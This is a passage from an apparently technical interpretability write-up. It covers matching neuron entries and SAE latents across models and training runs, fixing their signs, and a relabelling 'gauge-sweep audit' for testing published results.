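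Matching a new run to a reference run is also a convention, but its discontinuities occur where they matter less. If each source is given the sign that makes it correlate positively with its match in the reference run, the sign can jump only when the correlation is near zero, where the two sources have little in common.

### When there is nothing to match

The method always returns a complete matching, even when no real one exists. When Sweeney shuffled one model's tokens so that its values no longer corresponded to the other's, the method still paired every entry. It also gave 49.7% of the pairs a negative sign, so a large share of negative signs isn't evidence of real sign flips.

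Entries in one real model can have few counterparts in another. Sweeney paired every entry in Qwen2-1.5B with one in Qwen2.5-1.5B and fitted a sign for each pair, but on new text this matching predicted the entries' values worse than their averages would have. Only 15 of 1,536 entries had the same partner and sign on four sets of text. For the six of these with negative signs, Sweeney pushed an entry in one model and its partner in the other, then compared the effects on the outputs. The effects had a correlation of 0.189 when the second push used the fitted sign and −0.021 when it ignored the sign. These few matches are therefore probably real, though the link is weak.

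Matching SAE latents across seeds requires the same caution, since only about 30% of latents recurred in one large comparison. Each match should be reported with its correlation or cosine similarity, and a latent without a good match should count as missing. Averaging it with the closest candidate would blend different features, as sorting does when features are nearly tied.

Matching errors can also accumulate. Sweeney tracked the entries of models through 1,500 steps of further training by matching each saved copy to the next and chaining the results. In Qwen2.5-1.5B, this recovered 91.1% of the correspondences between runs, compared with 60.3% for matching the final models directly. But in one run of Llama-3.2-1B, two bad matches out of 750 scrambled nearly all the entries, leaving 0.29% correct. Keeping each entry's original number would have been right every time, because training had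 not reordered the entries.

### Shuffling as a test

Sweeney uses these symmetries in a test for published results called a gauge-sweep audit. A researcher applies a random change that should make no difference, confirms that the model behaves as before, and repeats the analysis. In four language models, Sweeney listed the ten residual-stream entries with the largest activation times gradient. After a random relabelling of the entries, the outputs had changed by only about 0.00002, but none of the ten original index numbers was still on the list. Translating the new numbers back restored all ten, which showed that the analysis had found the same entries both times.

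This relabelling doesn't test claims about SAE latents, because the latents keep their activations and indices if we adjust the SAE to match. To test such a claim, we have to relabel the latents themselves. For a ReLU SAE, we would shuffle and rescale them at random. For ICA, we would also flip signs at random.

In the two-latent example, shuffling or rescaling the latents can make "the first latent has the largest activation" false, but "the latent with the larger contribution norm fires on half of the inputs" remains true. For a TopK SAE that compares raw activations, the audit may only shuffle the latents or rescale them all by a common factor.

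Shuffling an ordered SAE's latents leaves its full reconstruction unchanged, so the SAE passes the first check if we look only at that reconstruction. But shuffling changes the reconstruction from the first latents. Swapping A and B raises the average error of the first latent alone from 3.2 to 18. Shuffling is therefore not a symmetry of the ordered SAE's training objective, and a latent's position is a result of training that we can test by refitting with another seed.
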